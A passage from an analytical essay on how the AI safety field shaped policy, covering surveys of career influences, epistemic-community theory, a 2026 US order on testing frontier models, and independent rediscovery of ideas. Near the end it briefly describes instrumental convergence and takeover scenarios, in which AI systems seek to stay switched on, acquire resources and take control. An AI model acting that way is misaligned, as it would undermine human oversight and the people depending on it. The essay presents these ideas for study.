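Even Ball's appointment involved both ideas and personal contacts. He told The Cognitive Revolution that he never applied. After the November 2024 election he published an essay on what the government should do about AI, and people he knew who were joining the administration contacted him. He then began talking with Michael Kratsios, the office's future director. The essay helped him get the post, which let him turn his ideas into policy.

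Ball says that by late April 2025 the plan's text was about 75 per cent similar to the final version. If he is right, most of the content can't be explained by Marco Rubio's reorganisation of the National Security Council in late May, when the council's AI work passed to Ball by default. The reorganisation may still have made his office stronger during the negotiations. Comparing the April draft with the July text would settle whether his estimate is right and show what the agencies changed.

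Ball also described ideas he left out or played down, which the plan itself doesn't show. The Institute for Progress, the think tank whose staff produce Statecraft, wanted data centres on federal land, with security conditions attached to the leases. Ball gave the idea less emphasis because he thought land was not the bottleneck and disliked making the government a landlord. Still, in September 2025 the Energy Department invited proposals for AI data centres at Idaho National Laboratory and required each to include a security plan. Ball also wanted a section on farming but had too few proposals he felt sure of.

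The plan drew a little over 10,000 public comments, and Ball found some of them, particularly on power for data centres, "enormously useful". If he had no connection with the commenters, this would be an example of ideas reaching an official without a personal tie. To check, someone would have to ask him which comments he meant. Even then, advice on electricity supply would be weak evidence about the influence of AI safety.

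Both interviews were friendly. Statecraft's host is a friend who had been on a trivia team with Ball, and the host of The Cognitive Revolution thought him perhaps the best person the administration could plausibly have picked. Ball's least flattering remarks about himself are therefore among the most believable. He said that others were better suited to carrying out the plan, and that his answer about how to do so probably dwelt on the parts he was good at. He also has first-hand knowledge only of 2025. When he says that White House staff heavily influenced the Biden administration's chip controls, he is repeating what he has heard, so his remark doesn't independently support the accounts of Saif Khan and his colleagues.

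### What 217 people credited for their careers

Between September and November 2020, Open Philanthropy surveyed people who worked on long-term risks, or wanted to, about what had been important in getting them there. Many worked on AI, while others worked on biosecurity or on building the effective altruism movement. Their answers describe what influenced researchers and other specialists, who may in turn influence laws.

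The sample was small and far from random. Open Philanthropy invited 242 people, and 217 replied. Since mid-2017, its staff and advisers had come to see most of those invited as having especially valuable careers. Each respondent could claim $200 for completing the questionnaire, which probably took about three hours. Some of the advisers who recommended people worked at organisations the questionnaire asked about.

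The survey began with an open question. Respondents listed anything since their early teens that had increased the good they expected to do, compared with similar people, and chose the four most important items. They saw a list of 34 organisations, writings and discussion groups only later, when they rated each one and named the three that had helped them most.

The open question produced 867 answers. About 38 per cent named a specific person, organisation, text or forum. The table shows roughly how those answers divided, with most of the right-hand column calculated from the rounded shares.

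| Type of influence | Share of specific answers | Share of all answers |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations | 40% | 15% |
| Particular people, through direct contact | 30% | 12% |
| Books, blogs and other writings | 15% | 6% |
| Local groups and online forums | 10% | 4% |

A headline figure of 40 per cent for organisations leaves out most of the answers, such as a supportive family or an open mind. Another 11 per cent of all answers credited effective altruism in general terms, for example "conversations with EAs". That is nearly twice the share for all named writings combined, and it resembles the diffuse influence that Weiss described.

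On the prepared list, which left out personal contacts, organisations got 60 to 70 per cent of the credit, writings 20 to 30 and groups 10 to 20. The items that did well on most measures included 80,000 Hours, local and university groups, and the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research centre that Nick Bostrom founded. The writings of Bostrom, the philosopher Peter Singer and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, also did well on most measures. The foundation had thought it plausible that a few efforts mattered more than 100 times as much as the rest. On its main points scale, the best performers scored about 40 times as high as the worst.

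The two kinds of question also show how much prompting can change an answer. Open Philanthropy itself ranked first or second when respondents worked from the list, but 13th or 15th when they had to name influences unaided. Respondents knew that the foundation was asking and could identify them, and some may have credited it for funding other items on the list. Its report advised readers to mostly ignore Open Philanthropy's ranking. A close look at 50 questionnaires found that about a fifth of respondents contradicted themselves by leaving an item out of their four biggest influences overall, then ranking it above one they had included.

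The foundation also weighted each reply by a confidential estimate of how much good the respondent's career would do. OpenAI did much better with the weights than without them, because its employees tended to have high weights and to credit their employer. The weighted results therefore depend partly on the foundation's judgment of the respondents.

### The author, the book or the forum

Many answers named something that belonged to more than one category, so the analysts needed rules for dividing the credit. If someone praised coaching from 80,000 Hours, the analysts gave half the credit to the organisation and half to the coach. They also split the credit for two joint training programmes equally between the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and the Center for Applied Rationality, as Anna Salamon, a co-founder of the Center, recommended. Like the equal split in the Shapley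 value, these rules are reasonable conventions rather than findings.

Grouping the answers differently would change the comparison between ideas, people and institutions. This table regroups the approximate shares from the open question, counting local groups and forums as institutions. The rows add up to 95 because the published shares are rounded.

| Rule for assigning credit | Ideas | People | Institutions |
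|---|---|---|---|
| Keep writings and people separate, as the survey did | 15 | 30 | 50 |
| Credit writings to their authors | 0 | 45 | 50 |
| Credit people to their employers | 15 | 0 | 80 |

The last row is an extreme case, since some of the people named may have been friends with no job in the field. The answers are the same in every row, but the category "people" either nearly matches institutions or disappears, depending on a choice the analyst makes afterwards.

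A second survey, in 2023, allows the same test on particular names. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, by a member of the foundation's grantmaking staff, reports how many of the 329 respondents listed each influence, unprompted, among their top four. University groups came first with 82, followed by 80,000 Hours with 66. Yudkowsky's writing had 37, and LessWrong, the forum that hosts much of it, had 12. Counting his writing toward the forum would raise its total to between 37 and 49, depending on how many people listed both. The Future of Humanity Institute had nine, but Bostrom and Toby Ord both worked there, and 12 people listed Bostrom's writing and 12 listed Ord's. Including their work would bring the institute's total to between 12 and 33.

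Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, told the same grantmaker that at 14 he read *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Yudkowsky's fan fiction, and that it led him to LessWrong and effective altruism. The story, its author and the forum each played a part, and Nanda also listed a summer camp, a university group and a call with 80,000 Hours. A simple rule can't sort influences like these into ideas, people and institutions.

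In the 2023 survey, 60 per cent of respondents put a programme or organisation that the foundation's team was funding among their top four influences. The post warns that some respondents came through organisations that do this kind of work, that they may have had the foundation in mind, and that the results mainly reflect the years 2020 to 2022. Rose, who ran the 2020 survey with a colleague, stressed that the data are mainly about success stories, which is a more basic limitation.

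A survey of people who entered the field can overstate a university group's influence. Suppose 1,000 students join a group and 50 of them later enter the field, while 30 of 1,000 similar students who don't join also enter it. A survey of the 80 entrants could find that 50 of them, or 63 per cent, credit the group. Yet about 30 of those 50 would have entered anyway, so the group accounts for only 20 of the 80 careers, or 25 per cent. To work this out, a researcher also has to count the students who never entered the field, and the survey leaves them out.

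### Seventeen experts on the movement's mistakes

Open Philanthropy mainly asked what had helped. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts from March 2023 to February 2024 and asked, among other questions, whether their community had made any big mistakes. There was no consensus, but several of the complaints were about the field's influence. Some thought the field had supported the leading AI companies and so encouraged a race between them. Others thought it had put people off with strange or extreme views, or had neglected policy for too long.

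Three respondents said the community was too close to the big companies, and four said its members didn't think enough for themselves. McLean didn't raise every topic with all 17 respondents, so more of them may have held these views. A reader commenting on *What do AI safety experts believe about the big picture* suggested that the complaints came from two camps, each criticizing the other. One wanted the field to be less theoretical, insular and extreme, and the other wanted it to be more independent of the companies and more interested in policy.

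Nobody at MIRI, one of the oldest organisations in the field, was available for an interview, so its staff couldn't explain their choices or correct the many respondents who criticised it. McLean also approached only people who already took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously. Testing the claim that extreme views drove people away would require testimony from people who left or never joined, because insiders can only guess at those people's reasons.

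### Facts about the alternative

Witnesses are most reliable about what they saw and did, such as who attended, what they read and what they rejected. They can't observe what would have happened otherwise, though they often speak as if they could. Marius Hobbhahn, who founded Apollo Research, said that it "definitely wouldn't exist without MATS", a training programme for AI safety researchers. He also credited personal grants, encouragement from his mentor and others, and the philanthropists who provided the starting capital. He may be right about all of them, but then each could be given full credit for Apollo's existence.

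Others describe an effect on timing. Catherine Brewer, a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy's successor, Coefficient Giving, guessed that friends at Oxford who already worried about AI had sped her up by about six months. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* also quotes a grantmaker who says they would probably have reached AI governance anyway, but that a grant and a fellowship made them useful much sooner. These answers are more modest than Hobbhahn's and perhaps more believable, but they are still guesses.

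Interviewers can improve on such guesses by asking about plans and offers that existed at the time. Nanda says he expected to go into finance and came close to accepting a full-time job at Jane Street, a trading firm. A dated letter could confirm the offer, although it couldn't show whether he would have stayed in finance. Policymakers can similarly say who else was on the shortlist and which draft would have gone forward if a memo had arrived too late. The people who drafted Executive Order 14110 can't know which threshold they would have chosen without the July paper or RAND's advice, but they may well remember whether an earlier draft already included the 10^26 threshold, and who had sent it.

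## AI safety as an epistemic community

Officials can often remember whom they were listening to when they changed their minds, even if they can't name the study that persuaded them. Political scientists have a theory about such groups, which Haas (1992) called epistemic communities in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a special issue of the journal International Organization. He argued that they can change what a government believes its interests are, whereas many theories of the time assumed that governments already knew their interests.

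### How experts come to steer a government

Haas defined an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in some domain and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers need. Its members may come from several disciplines, but they share four things:

1. Values that give them a reason to act.
2. Causal beliefs about what produces the problems in their domain, and so about which policies would help.
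3. Tests of validity, meaning standards for judging whether a claim in the domain is sound.
4. A common policy enterprise, a set of practices that they direct at those problems in the belief that people will be better off.

Economists as a profession largely agree on what counts as good evidence, but they differ too much over values and policy to qualify as an epistemic community. A campaign group may share values and policy goals but have no common standard of evidence.

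The process starts with uncertainty. In the 1970s chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons, gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer. Only specialists could explain to a minister how this would happen and what would follow if governments restricted the gases. Haas added that officials often don't notice how little they understand until a crisis or shock disrupts their habits, and that the experts' own findings can be that shock.

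The specialists' interpretation of the problem then shapes the bargaining. Officials who accept that spray cans raise the risk of skin cancer will argue about how fast to cut production and who should pay. Meanwhile, members of the community take posts in government agencies and international secretariats, where they keep advising after the alarm has passed. Many such posts were available, since 118 countries set up agencies for the environment and natural resources between 1972 and 1982. Haas thought institutions formed this way could keep countries cooperating even after the balance of power behind the original deal had shifted.

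In this account, an idea, a group of people and a set of institutions are parts of a single cause. This fits cases such as the chip controls, where an argument reached the White House along with people who believed it. But because the theory predicts that these channels arrive together, it is poorly suited to separating their effects. Haas's contributors compared policymakers in one country over time, and compared countries where an expert community was active with countries where none was. These comparisons cover only two of the eight possible combinations of channels, all three present and all three absent, and historians mostly had examples of those already.

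*Learning to Learn*, by Haas and Haas, partly separates the role of ideas from that of institutions. It offers a scheme for coding the organisational features that help an institution turn experts' shared vision into action, separately from the vision itself. A researcher could do the same with government bodies that test AI models, for example by comparing two institutes whose staff hold the same beliefs but only one of which has a budget and a right to see unreleased models.

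### Arms control, from American seminars to a Soviet signature

The special issue's closest precedent for AI safety is nuclear strategy, because its experts also claimed to know about a catastrophe nobody had lived through. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, credited an American community with a key role in creating the practice of nuclear arms control. He described this as a kind of evolution in which experts produce new ideas, governments select some, and those ideas spread.

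Thomas Schelling and other strategists at RAND, Harvard and MIT proposed a new purpose for arms negotiations. Diplomats in the 1950s talked mostly of disarmament, meaning fewer weapons and eventually none. The strategists wanted to make deterrence stable, so that neither side could gain by striking first, and enemies could cooperate on that while remaining enemies. They reached the odd conclusion that defences are dangerous, because a country able to shoot down incoming missiles could attack without fearing retaliation. Its opponent would then have to build more missiles, or fire early in a crisis. The strategists worked out much of this at a summer study in 1960, and the next year Schelling and Morton Halperin published what became the standard statement of it.

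The Kennedy administration then took on several of the strategists as officials or advisers, and in 1961 the United States founded an Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. The Soviet government took longer to persuade. American and Soviet scientists discussed nuclear dangers at the Pugwash conferences, a series of private meetings. In June 1967 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara put the case against missile defence to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, who was indignant at the suggestion that a country might be wrong to defend its people. Five years later the Soviet Union signed a treaty that limited each side to two missile-defence sites.

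Part of the evidence is an argument by elimination. *The emergence of cooperation* points out that there had been no nuclear war to learn from, so leaders' expectations of one depended on theories and models, which the strategists had written. The rest is a historical sequence from the experts' proposals to their adoption in Washington and their spread abroad. The argument by elimination is good evidence that leaders came to think in the strategists' terms, but much weaker evidence about why Moscow signed the treaty. By 1972 the Soviet defences around Moscow were of doubtful value, the Americans were building their own system, and a race would have been expensive. A Soviet leader who had never heard of Schelling had reasons to accept limits, so the treaty may have been overdetermined.

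Still, the Soviet half comes close to a mixed case. The American strategists held no posts in Moscow, and American foundations didn't pay the officials who made the decision. If those officials accepted the reasoning as well as the treaty, the idea reached Moscow without its institutions. Americans did spend years explaining it in person, however, so its spread still involved people.

### Does AI safety qualify?

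AI safety researchers agree that AI could do great harm and that somebody should prevent it, but they dispute much else, including the name of the field. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend a broad definition that includes any research aimed at preventing or reducing harms from AI. AI safety researchers often define the field more narrowly, by catastrophic risks from future systems or as a branch of safety engineering. The choice of definition matters for Haas's test because the broad one brings in specialists in bias and privacy, many of whom think that talk of catastrophe distracts from present injustice. The resulting field is larger but has fewer shared values.

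Agreement on causal beliefs seems stronger, at least among people who work on catastrophic risk. McLean asked 17 of them how a disaster might come about and told them to give their own views rather than defer to others, which makes any agreement more informative. Many expected the first human-level AI to be a scaled-up system similar to existing language models, and the most common disaster scenario was a system with the wrong goals taking control. But McLean had picked people who already took such risks seriously, so some of the agreement was due to selection.

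The field is weakest on shared tests of validity. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem, without academia's problems but perhaps also without some of its strengths. Some members treat a careful forum post or a forecast as evidence about systems that nobody has built yet, while others trust only experiments on existing models. A chemist who doubted the ozone theory could send up a balloon and measure the chlorine. For most of AI safety's history nobody could run a comparable test, though experiments on recent models come closer.

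Members also do not share a single policy, as their 2023 split over licences for developers showed. Adler gives a reason not to make too much of this, because he found that the arms control community was itself a collection of factions that shared common ground against various rivals. Most of AI safety's factions also agreed that someone outside the company should find out what a powerful model can do before its public release.

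Haas himself was more concerned about division. He wrote that when experts split into contending camps, politics tends to settle the issue more than technical merit does. A government that hears from several camps may combine their ideas, as the US government did in Executive Order 14110, which included both compute thresholds and protections against discrimination. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* traces the order's idea of safety to more than one community. The AI safety field's biggest American success was therefore partly the work of other communities.

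### Forums, career advice, forecasts and prizes

Haas's four features describe a community that already exists. *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, examines how the AI safety community sustains itself. It covers online forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. According to Princeton CITP, the technology policy centre where Ahmed and several of the others worked, the paper finds that the community sustains itself through practices that tie moral convictions to claims of knowledge.

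These practices reinforce one another. A computer science student might read *Superintelligence* in a campus group and argue about it on a forum. Career advisers who share the group's concerns suggest a job at an AI company, where she reads safety research that researchers have posted to the same forum, and perhaps adds her own. Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive shape her sense of how urgent the work is. Funders also offer prizes for work on the questions they care about. In 2023, for example, Open Philanthropy offered $225,000 for essays on how soon artificial general intelligence would come and how likely it was to end in catastrophe. The foundation invited writers to change its mind, so a sceptic could win, but only by accepting its choice of questions.

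Ahmed and colleagues call the field an epistemic community, by which they mean a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge, a looser definition than Haas's. Their other term, epistemic culture, is associated with the sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina, who used it for the everyday practices by which a science such as particle physics decides what it knows. An epistemic culture can thrive without policymakers knowing about it, whereas Haas's communities by definition seek to influence policy. Evidence that AI safety has a strong epistemic culture is therefore evidence about how its members come to agree. It is also a reason to discount their agreement somewhat, because people who learned from the same forum and advisers did not form their views independently.

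The project's summary makes one claim about influence, which is that the spread of members through companies, universities and policy organisations "ensures their continued input" into the debate about AI. That may be true, but a hostile administration can ignore their input for a long time.

### Two rivals compared

In *Existential Risk*, a William & Mary thesis, Kalish (2025) applied Haas's theory to the United States and China between 2015 and 2024 to ask why a transnational coalition of researchers, scientists and advocates had failed to win lasting influence in either country. Kalish found that the AI safety community had many of the attributes Haas listed. The Biden administration was receptive at first, but political fragmentation and pressure for deregulation later pushed safety aside. In China, the state supported AI ethics principles and gave experts a place in its institutions,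 but its policy put ideological conformity and national security first. Kalish concluded that great-power competition can sideline even a robust community of experts when its agenda conflicts with what states think they need to stay ahead.

The conclusion is plausible, but the comparison can't establish it. The United States and China are the two rivals, so both the supposed cause and the disappointing outcome were present in each case. Kalish would need a country where the community was active but the pressure to win was weaker, and Britain is a candidate. Its AI Security Institute survived the change of government in 2024, and Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, judge that it reflects a more institutionalised government role in testing models than the American arrangement does. However, Britain differs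 from both powers in many other ways, including the size of its AI industry.

Rivalry with China has also helped parts of the field's agenda. Some of the officials behind the chip controls worried about artificial general intelligence, and competition with China made the controls politically possible. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that the industry's biggest players consistently promoted the race with China, which would make it as much a rival group's argument as a condition of world politics. In the podcast episode *AI Safety’s Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed traces much of the AI safety community's own urgency to American anti-China sentiment. If she is right, part of what Kalish treats as an external obstacle came from within that community.

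Events in China also complicate the verdict of failure. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), a Washington think tank, discussion of AI safety among Chinese experts changed significantly in the two years to August 2024. In February 2025 China launched an AI safety and development association, which describes itself as the counterpart of other countries' safety institutes. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) says China was speaking more concretely about catastrophic risks while also pushing AI harder as a source of growth. A government that listens to its experts on some things could do both. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* finds that dense personal networks hold the joint research field together but that its work rarely reaches policymakers. It recommends briefings, work on technical standards and moving researchers into government, all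 of which are ways to build the foothold that Haas thought a community needs.

### Coalitions and windows

Two other frameworks cover much of the same ground, but neither gives experts such a central role. In the late 1980s the political scientist Paul Sabatier described policy as a contest between advocacy coalitions. A coalition includes politicians, officials, lobbyists, journalists and researchers who share core beliefs and work together for a decade or more. Its members learn from evidence, but mostly about details. Policy changes direction when an election or an outside shock lets a different coalition take charge. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* complains that a technical community sounded the alarm before building a coalition with broad appeal, which makes sense in Sabatier's terms.

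John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) puts more weight on timing. It argues that problems, proposals and political moods develop separately, in what Kingdon called streams. Specialists keep proposals in circulation for years, often without anyone adopting them. When a problem becomes pressing and the political mood allows action, a window opens and officials take up a proposal that is ready, whether or not they share the beliefs of whoever wrote it.

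Experts can matter under all three frameworks, so finding that they mattered doesn't help to choose between them. The frameworks differ on what happens when opponents of AI safety rules hold power and a new model frightens those opponents.

| Framework | What moves policy | What the new policy should look like |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic community | Officials come to accept the experts' account of causes | It covers the range of dangers that the experts stress |
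| Advocacy coalitions | The coalition in power acts on its core beliefs | It leaves those beliefs intact and changes secondary matters, unless the coalition loses control |
| Multiple streams | A problem, a ready proposal and a favourable mood coincide | It applies an existing proposal to the problem of the moment |

### From revocation to a testing scheme

Something close to this test took place in the United States. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, and a month later Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". By June the US AI Safety Institute had become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Policy changed when an election changed the coalition in power, as Sabatier would expect. Haas's theory fits the case less well, because he expected footholds in agencies to keep a policy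 going, and this policy ended even though the agency survived.

Then Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials, and on 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". As Levi and colleagues explain, the order gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it more widely, starting with trusted partners chosen jointly with the government. The order also set up a clearinghouse to find and fix software vulnerabilities, and it explicitly does not authorise mandatory licences or permits.

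The scope of the order counts against a strong version of Haas's account. AI safety researchers worry about engineered pathogens and about systems that escape human control, and the testing scheme covers neither. Suppose, with invented numbers, that officials who had absorbed the field's account of the danger had a 0.3 chance of writing an order limited to hacking, and officials who wanted a tool for one problem had a 0.8 chance. If both explanations start out equally likely, the narrow scope lowers the probability that the officials had absorbed the field's account from 50 to about 27 per cent. The choice of agency also counts against Haas's account. On his theory, one would expect the officials who had worked with the field since 2023 to run the scheme, but Levi and colleagues do not list those officials' centre among the bodies that the director must consult.

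Sabatier's framework fits better, because the ban on licensing preserved the governing coalition's most important belief. It fits less well with the defeat of David Sacks and his allies, who had opposed any such scheme. Kingdon's framework fits both the narrow scope and the speed. One reader of the newsletter Transformer counted eleven days between the version Trump dropped and the one he signed.

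The test does not rule out Haas's theory. He noted that scholars disagree about what leaders do after a shock. Some think leaders defer to whoever can offer credible technical advice, while others think they accept only advice that serves goals they already had. The administration already wanted to protect power stations from hackers. Policymakers may also learn after a policy is adopted rather than before. After the signing, Senator Ted Cruz, who had long dismissed fears about AI, urged Congress to "address catastrophic risk", which is broader than anything the testing scheme required.

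### Was the order inevitable?

Transformer's *Trump's AI executive order was inevitable* explains the order without crediting experts. Opponents of regulation had assumed that models would never become powerful enough to threaten national security. It argues that once Mythos did, any government would have had to respond, and that the models' capabilities mattered more than anything their defenders could do.

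This argument is convincing about timing. The administration did nothing with the field's proposals for sixteen months, though they were available throughout, and they were no more persuasive in May 2026. Then a model changed, and policy changed within weeks. It also matters that the administration was among the least sympathetic the field could have faced.

But some response was much more likely than this particular one. The government could have only patched its own computers, which the order also tells it to do. It could have bought exclusive use of the model, classified it, restricted its export or required a licence. Instead, it chose to test models before release in cooperation with their developers. Levi and colleagues see the scheme as a continuation of the voluntary commitments of 2023, in which companies promised to test their systems before release. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic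 also agreed to give the American institute access to major new models before their public release. By 2026 the companies knew how to hand over an unreleased model, and government staff had practice in examining one. Without that experience, it would have been hard to set a 60-day deadline.

But computer security specialists, like AI safety researchers, had an option ready. Under their custom of coordinated disclosure, whoever finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately and allows time for a repair before publishing. Google's bug-hunting team has long allowed 90 days, the same period as in the draft that Trump dropped. Nobody has shown that the drafters had this custom in mind, and 90 is a common number. But the custom is meant to give defenders a head start, as the order apparently was, and officials from the cyber agencies would have known the custom well.

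Mythos therefore best explains why the administration acted when it did, and earlier work by AI safety researchers, companies and officials helps to explain what it did. In the United States, no such order appeared while there were prepared options but no alarm, and one appeared when there were both, so the options were not enough on their own. Testing whether they were necessary would require a case in which a government with no prepared options became alarmed by a model, and after 2023 no government was in that position.

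The alarm came from within the field. Haas observed that a community can itself generate the information that shocks officials into listening. Anthropic, a company close to the field, tested its Mythos model for dangerous skills and told the government what it found. A company without those habits might have released the model first. Officials might then have learned what the model could do from an attack, and written a harsher order.

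### Who counts as a member

Several officials in the Trump White House pushed for the June order over Sacks's opposition. An analyst who favors Haas's theory might now describe them as part of the AI safety community, since they wanted what it wanted. If they had lost, the same analyst would probably have called them cybersecurity officials. A theory that identifies a community's members by who got their way can't be proved wrong, and this is the most damaging objection to much of the work on epistemic communities. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, notes that most of that work studied groups of scientists through single cases, and that the idea had not evolved much beyond the original special issue. Single cases tend to be successes, because few scholars write about expert networks that had no influence.

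The theory's treatment of power is also thin, though less naive than critics sometimes suggest. Haas conceded that the distribution of power strongly affects how far states follow experts, and that earlier studies had found scientists' influence on American policy slight and short-lived. In the special issue, John Ikenberry studied the economists who helped plan the post-war economy and found that experts could agree only on matters at some distance from everyday politics. Haas had no way to say in advance how much power an opposing interest needs before expertise stops mattering. In 2023 AI policy was still obscure enough for a small network to draft large parts of it. By 2026 presidents, billionaires and campaign funds were fighting over it, and by Ikenberry's reasoning the same network should have had less influence, even if its members were better informed.

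Cross proposes treating influence as a matter of degree and asking how strong a community is, instead of whether one exists. Measuring influence fairly requires a membership list drawn up before the outcome. AI safety has such a list in the hundreds of people who signed the Center for AI Safety's statement in May 2023. A researcher could record what each signatory asked governments to do that summer, including requests that nobody in government answered, and count how many had become policy by June 2026.

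## Independent rediscovery of AI safety ideas

Counting how many of the signatories' requests became policy would show how often the field got what it wanted, but not whether somebody else would have asked for the same things. Independent rediscovery gives some evidence on that question. Suppose one researcher publishes a way of testing AI models in 2017, and another, who has never heard of her, publishes the same method in 2020. Without the first researcher, the method would still have been published in 2020, so she mostly deserves credit for making it available three years earlier.

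### How common multiples are

Sociologists call a discovery a multiple if two or more people make it independently, and a singleton if only one person does. Ogburn and Thomas (1922), in *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, listed 148 multiples and argued that someone is bound to make an invention once its ingredients exist. Kelly (2010), in *Convergence*, says Ogburn and Thomas searched biographies, letters and notebooks for cases between 1420 and 1901. They found five claimants to the steamboat and six to the electric railway.

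The sociologist Robert Merton went further in 1961, claiming that all discoveries are in principle multiples, meaning that more than one person makes them independently. *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes this claim and his conclusion that singletons, which only one person makes, need a special explanation. One of his examples was Henry Cavendish, who left many discoveries unpublished when he died, which others made again without knowing of his work. Merton (1963) added that scientists, lawyers, Marxists and anti-Marxists had all been pointing out multiples for a century and a half, so the idea of multiple discovery was itself a multiple.

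In the late 1970s the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton showed that chance could produce much the same pattern. His model assigns successes to possible discoveries at random, so the chance that exactly *k* people make a given discovery is e^(−μ)μᵏ/k!, where μ is the average number of people who make each possible discovery. The table uses 1,000 possible discoveries and a μ of 1, as the historian Derek de Solla Price did in 1963, and compares the result with Merton's list of 264 multiples.

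| Independent discoverers | Expected by chance | Merton's list |
|---|---|---|
| None | 368 | – |
| One | 368 | – |
| Two | 184 | 179 |
| Three | 61 | 51 |
| Four | 15 | 17 |
| Five or more | 4 | 17 |

The model fits the counts of discoveries made independently two, three and four times quite well, but it also predicts that 368 of the 1,000 possible discoveries are never made. A long list of multiples can therefore exist even if more than a third of possible discoveries are missed.

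The bottom row fits badly. In *Is Science Inevitable?*, Li, Lin and Wu (2025) found the same excess of large groups in four collections, including Simonton's own list of 1,434 multiples. They concluded that multiples are not independent events, but still thought Merton was right about inevitability. Their newest collection relies on the disruption index, a citation measure that *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation* (2026) rejects as invalid, though the older lists don't use it. A more basic problem with the newest collection is that Li and colleagues group papers together when they displace the same earlier paper, so the papers in each group share a predecessor by definition.

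None of these lists can show how common multiples are, because they leave out discoveries made only once. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* collects studies that count both. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 63 per cent said a rival had beaten them to a result at least once, but only 1.2 per cent said it had already happened on their current project. If they were halfway through on average, rivals would get there first on about 2.5 per cent of projects. In structural biology, where a database records nearly every finished protein model before publication, the figure was 2.9 per cent.

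If a rival has a 2 to 3 per cent chance of reaching an idea in any given year, the chance that nobody reaches it in 20 years is 54 to 67 per cent (0.97²⁰ to 0.98²⁰). Important ideas attract more people, though, and if the yearly chance is 10 per cent, the chance that nobody reaches the idea falls to 12 per cent. Clancy concludes that ideas have backups if people can see their importance in advance, and that ideas that look important only afterwards are fragile. He also cites a Harvard mathematician who was stuck on a problem for 20 years, until the Cold War ended and he learned that Soviet scientists had done a lot of work on similar problems.

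Much early AI safety work was fragile in this way because few researchers in 2005 thought the subject deserved their time. By 2023, thousands of people were studying the same problems. Someone else would therefore have been much more likely to reach a given idea within a year in 2023 than in 2005.

### What an earlier discovery is worth

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom repeats a colleague's joke that a Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, proves that the winner could have done something important and didn't. Häggström (2014) asked angry mathematicians to keep reading, because Bostrom wasn't calling their theorems worthless. His point was that the value of discovering a result is the value of having it earlier than it would otherwise have arrived. As a rough formula,

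value of the discovery ≈ benefit per year × years gained

Suppose the Toronto method prevents $10 million of harm a year (an invented figure). Its author's three-year lead was then worth $30 million, even if people use the method for a century.

Usually nobody knows when the rival would have appeared, so the years gained are an average over the possibilities. With a 50 per cent chance of a 2-year wait, a 30 per cent chance of 5 years and a 20 per cent chance of 20, the average is 1 + 1.5 + 4 = 6.5 years, worth $65 million. More than half of that comes from the 20-year wait, the least likely case. Two people may therefore disagree about an author's importance only because they differ over the small chance of a very long wait, even if both think a rival would probably have appeared soon.

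Discovering an idea years before others matters only if somebody uses it in the meantime. Gregor Mendel published his laws of inheritance in 1866, but biologists ignored them until others rediscovered them in 1900, so his 34-year lead made very little difference.

The formula fails when early timing has lasting effects. Suppose AI companies agree on a testing standard in 2018 and keep it for 30 years. The Toronto method is available by then and raises the chance of a good standard from 20 to 60 per cent. A good standard is worth $10 million a year, or $300 million in total, so the method adds 40 per cent of that, or $120 million. The formula would still give $30 million because the Seoul researcher was only three years behind, even though the companies had already chosen by 2020. Something like this can happen in law, where legislators keep copying a definition after the original rule is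 gone, as California did with the 10^26 threshold.

According to *Superintelligence 29*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, Bostrom concluded that researchers should work on questions that need answers by a certain time, such as how to make AI safe. He reasoned that many other questions in mathematics and philosophy can wait for better-equipped people or machines.

### Four ideas and their predecessors

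The table gives the main dates for four ideas that were important in AI safety.

| Idea | Earlier work | Later work | Relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instrumental convergence | Turing 1951, Good 1965, an example of Minsky's | Omohundro 2008, Bostrom 2012 | Partial matches, then a descendant |
| Learning from human preferences | Two European groups, 2011 | Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | Near-multiple in 2011, then a descendant |
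| Mesa-optimisation and goal misgeneralisation | "Optimization daemons", by 2016 | Hubinger and colleagues 2019, Langosco and colleagues from 2021 | Descendants, with partial matches outside the field |
| Scaling laws | Hestness and colleagues, 2017 | Kaplan and colleagues, 2020 | Close match with shared ancestry |

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources, because these help with almost any goal. Alan Turing said in a 1951 lecture that machines would probably outstrip us and that we should expect them to take control at some stage. I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing as a wartime codebreaker, wrote in 1965 that machines able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". Neither explained why a machine with a harmless goal would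 try to take control. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky came closer with his example of a machine that is told to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem, and takes over the Earth's resources to build more computers.

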